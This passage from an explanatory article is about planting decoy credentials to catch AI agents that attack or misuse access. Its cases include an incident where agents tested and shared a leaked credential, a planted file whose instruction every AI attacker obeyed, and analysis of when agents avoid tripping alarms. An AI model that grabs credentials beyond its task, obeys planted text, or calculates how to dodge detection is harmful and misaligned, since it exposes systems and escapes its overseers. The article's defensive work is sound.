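It is probably better to instruct the agent to use only credentials issued for the current task, without mentioning any decoy. This discourages it from using any other keys it finds, real or fake. It also makes an alert more informative, since an agent that tries credentials.legacy has broken an explicit instruction. The instruction doesn't prevent prompt injection, so it can't replace the boundaries.

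Experiments on human attackers suggest that a general warning about decoys helps them much less than technical details do. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a team of three professional testers who attacked a research network four times. Knowing that the network contained decoys didn't help the testers avoid them. Before the fourth attack, the researchers gave the testers the decoy product's user guide. The testers learned from it what triggered an alert, and they avoided detection. Whether AI agents would respond the same way is unknown, but the result is a good reason to keep technical details out of an agent's instructions.

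### Upkeep and testing

Decoys disappear when a company replaces or wipes the machines that hold them. If it does this to 5% of its laptops each month and never replants the decoys, 0.95¹², or 54%, of the original decoys will remain after a year. A detection rate of 60% would then fall to about 32%, and in the earlier example, 3.4 attempts would get through instead of 2. Software such as GitGuardian's can replace missing decoys. A company without such software can add decoys to the standard image it uses to set up new machines, as long as every copy gets its own key.

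Routine cleanup can also remove decoys. An administrator searching for cloud identities unused for 90 days will find the canary identities and may delete them. The company therefore has to exempt them, but the list of exemptions identifies the decoys, so it needs to be stored where neither the agent nor anyone using its credentials can access it.

TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* warns that an unconvincing decoy loses credibility, while one that copies real infrastructure too closely may reveal that infrastructure's design or naming conventions. The risk of revealing these details matters most for decoys on the public internet, because a thief who can read the decoy on the developer's laptop can usually read the real names beside it.

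An untouched decoy and one with a broken alert both produce no alerts, so the team should trigger each kind of decoy on a schedule and check the log entry, the page, the automatic revocation and the refusal of the next request. Some tests should take place at weekends without warning the people on duty, because a test at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday is weak evidence of what would happen on a Saturday night. If 30 such tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the 3/*n* rule.

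Those tests show whether the alarm works, but not whether an attacker would set it off. To estimate *c*, the team can place a test agent behind a boundary, as if prevention had already failed, and tell it to find something worth stealing. The team then counts how often the agent touches a decoy before it reaches its goal. This takes more work than a simple alarm test, and the result applies only to that agent and that task.

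### Who answers

In ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy*, Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig says decoys work only if the organisation is ready to monitor them and respond. He thinks they suit organisations with mature security programmes. A company with one part-time administrator may get little from a fake network of servers that needs constant attention. But it can still use a few canary keys, as long as an alert automatically cancels the agent's access and then pages a named person.

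In the running example, the alert should go to both the developer, who can say whether she asked the agent to look for another key, and the security team, who can tell whether the same address has appeared elsewhere. The automatic step shouldn't wait for either of them. Lee reports that a post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach, which he helped to write, recommends giving agents named human owners and agreeing in advance who has the authority to shut them down. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so it helps to decide beforehand who can stop an agent without asking permission.

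### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would cause low, moderate or high harm. All three baselines include system monitoring (SI-4). None includes SC-26, which covers decoys, or SI-20, which covers marking data to find out whether it has left the organisation, so an agency can meet even the highest baseline without using honeytokens.

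The NIST control SC-26 calls for components designed to be attacked, so that the organisation can detect, deflect and study attacks. NIST renamed it from "Honeypots" to "Decoys" in the fifth revision, as Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys* notes. The control's guidance says that decoys need isolation to keep malicious code from spreading to real systems, and that some uses may require legal advice first. Both cautions matter more for a working decoy server than for a fake key in a text file.

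In May 2026, NIST included decoys in its enhanced requirements for protecting sensitive government information, but said it did not expect agencies to select every requirement.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, describes results to achieve and leaves the methods to the organisation. Its Protect function covers access control and other safeguards, Detect covers finding possible attacks, and Respond covers acting on them. The framework's list of results doesn't mention decoys, but a separate list of optional examples suggests, under Detect, monitoring decoys, including decoy accounts, for any use.

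The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) goes further in *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*, a guide from September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*, CISA assumes that intruders will eventually gain some access, and recommends placing tripwires in high-value areas and testing continually with simulated attacks. None of the guide's measures are mandatory. CISA presents decoys as an addition to "zero trust", which checks every request, even from inside the network. It rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high. Unlike Clark, the guide addresses small and medium-sized organisations, which suits its focus on honeytokens.

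The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tested decoys with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The NCSC found a strong case for wider use, and most of the organisations it surveyed thought decoys could be valuable. But it had trouble obtaining measures of what the decoys had achieved, so the trials are better evidence that organisations like decoys than of how many intrusions decoys stop. It also found that suppliers used terms inconsistently. Badly configured decoys may miss attacks, create false confidence or give attackers a way in, the NCSC warned, according to Briefly's *NCSC finds cyber deception tools work, if deployed right*.

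Guidance specific to agents tends to begin with limits on what they can do. The NCSC's warning about prompt injection recommends restricted privileges and monitoring. In its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, advises giving agents no more autonomy than their tasks need. A company could follow either recommendation without planting a decoy. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which is not an official body, have called honeypots promising and underused for securing agents.

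### Delay and doubt

Some advocates think a decoy can be useful even if nobody touches it. Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace of OpenAI discussed the Hugging Face breach in their Black Hat talk, *The "Breaking" News*, on 5 August 2026. Cox quotes their advice that honeytokens can make an agent unsure whether a credential is usable or will trigger an investigation. "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker," they concluded. In Schwartau's terms, this uncertainty increases P, the time that protection delays the attacker.

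Ferguson-Walter's experiments with human testers support this. In the first, the testers aimed 83% of their exploit attempts at decoys, which made up only 19% of the machines. Before the third attack, the researchers told the testers that decoys were present when there were none. The testers spent a lot of time looking for decoys and confidently identified real machines as fake. Even with the user guide, the testers could avoid detection only by using slower methods.

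The larger Tularosa Study involved more than 130 professionals, who worked alone on a test network with 50 real machines. Some of them also faced 50 decoys, and everyone in that group triggered a decoy alert before exploiting a real machine. Those who knew that deception might be present targeted twice as many decoys, on average, as those who didn't. About 25% of the group with both decoys and a warning tried to use stolen credentials, compared with 53% of the group with neither. Those two groups differed in both decoys and warning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of doubt.

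These conditions favoured the decoys, which made up half of the network. The participants also faced no live defenders and had little time, which Ferguson-Walter thinks probably made many of them less cautious. The finding that a warning can help is still interesting, because 90% of participants in the NCSC's trials said they wouldn't publicly announce that they use deception.

Doubt may affect an AI agent differently. Suppose an attacker thinks a credential has a probability *q* of being fake. Let *G* be the gain from a working credential and *L* the loss from setting off an alarm. Trying the credential is worthwhile if

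(1 − q)G > qL

A human criminal may have a large *L*, because an alarm can end weeks of work and possibly lead to arrest. An agent that can easily start again has a small *L*, so it has little reason not to try everything. It then sets off more alarms but isn't slowed down much. If *L* is large, the agent may leave the credentials alone, which protects the real ones but produces fewer alerts. A defender can benefit from delay or from detection, but has fewer chances to detect an attacker who holds back more.

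Experiments with agents give mixed results. Tracebit's false security report made four models wary of real targets, but many of the agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested suspected a trap and kept attacking.

CounterCraft, which sells decoys, notes in *Deception Made OpenAI's List of Countermeasures. Here's Why* (2026) that the agents in the OpenAI incident tested a leaked credential before telling the others about it. It argues that each such check uses time and computing power. But trying a key takes seconds, so it matters more that testing a fake one would trigger an alert. CounterCraft also argues that one fake credential could mislead a whole group of agents that share what they find. Sharing could equally help the attackers, because a single agent that recognised the fake could warn the rest.

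Infosecurity Magazine quotes Crystal Morin of Sysdig on a trap her team set in a vulnerable container. The trap was a file with text telling any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker the team tracked repeated the marker, but a human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and carried on. Morin cautions that distracting an attacker does not contain it.

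### Which to do first

Sceptics usually accept that decoys can catch intruders, but think most security teams have more urgent work. In 2018, Josh Zelonis of the research firm Forrester said companies' interest was lukewarm because a deception product was one more thing on the network to deal with. The *AI Vulnerability Storm* briefing, which the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and others published in 2026, puts decoys ninth in a list of 11 actions. It recommends starting most of the critical actions within a week, but allows 90 days for decoys. Insurance policies, contracts and major security frameworks have generally not required decoys, so teams can postpone them indefinitely.

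Advocates answer that honeytokens take little effort and can reveal weaknesses that nobody has found. Grafana's canary key led staff to an insecure automated job they hadn't known about. The Hugging Face post-mortem recommends using deception liberally. Lee, who co-wrote it, says it promotes decoys from "a nice-to-have to a first-class control", but tells readers to discount his enthusiasm because of his role. The Cloud Security Alliance published both the post-mortem and the briefing that ranks deception ninth, which suggests that the question is unsettled even within one organisation.

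Someone still has to fix a weakness after it is found. In Ghifiardi's second study, removing the leaked key stopped the exports whether or not a decoy replaced it. OpenAI's speakers also did not present decoys as a substitute for basic controls. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Dalton as saying that agents are limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can reach, so segmenting networks and granting least privilege remain as important as ever.

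Much of the dispute depends on how good a company's prevention already is. In another invented example, a company's defences stop 80 of 100 attempts. A week spent removing exposed keys would raise this to 90, cutting the number that get through from 20 to 10. A week spent planting decoys that caught 30% of successful attempts in time would cut it only to 14. Once prevention stops 95 of 100, another week of work on it might stop just one more, leaving four, while the same decoys would leave 3.5. The company should probably do the larger clean-up first and the larger decoy programme later. A single canary key takes minutes to create, so it can go onto the developer's laptop during the clean-up.
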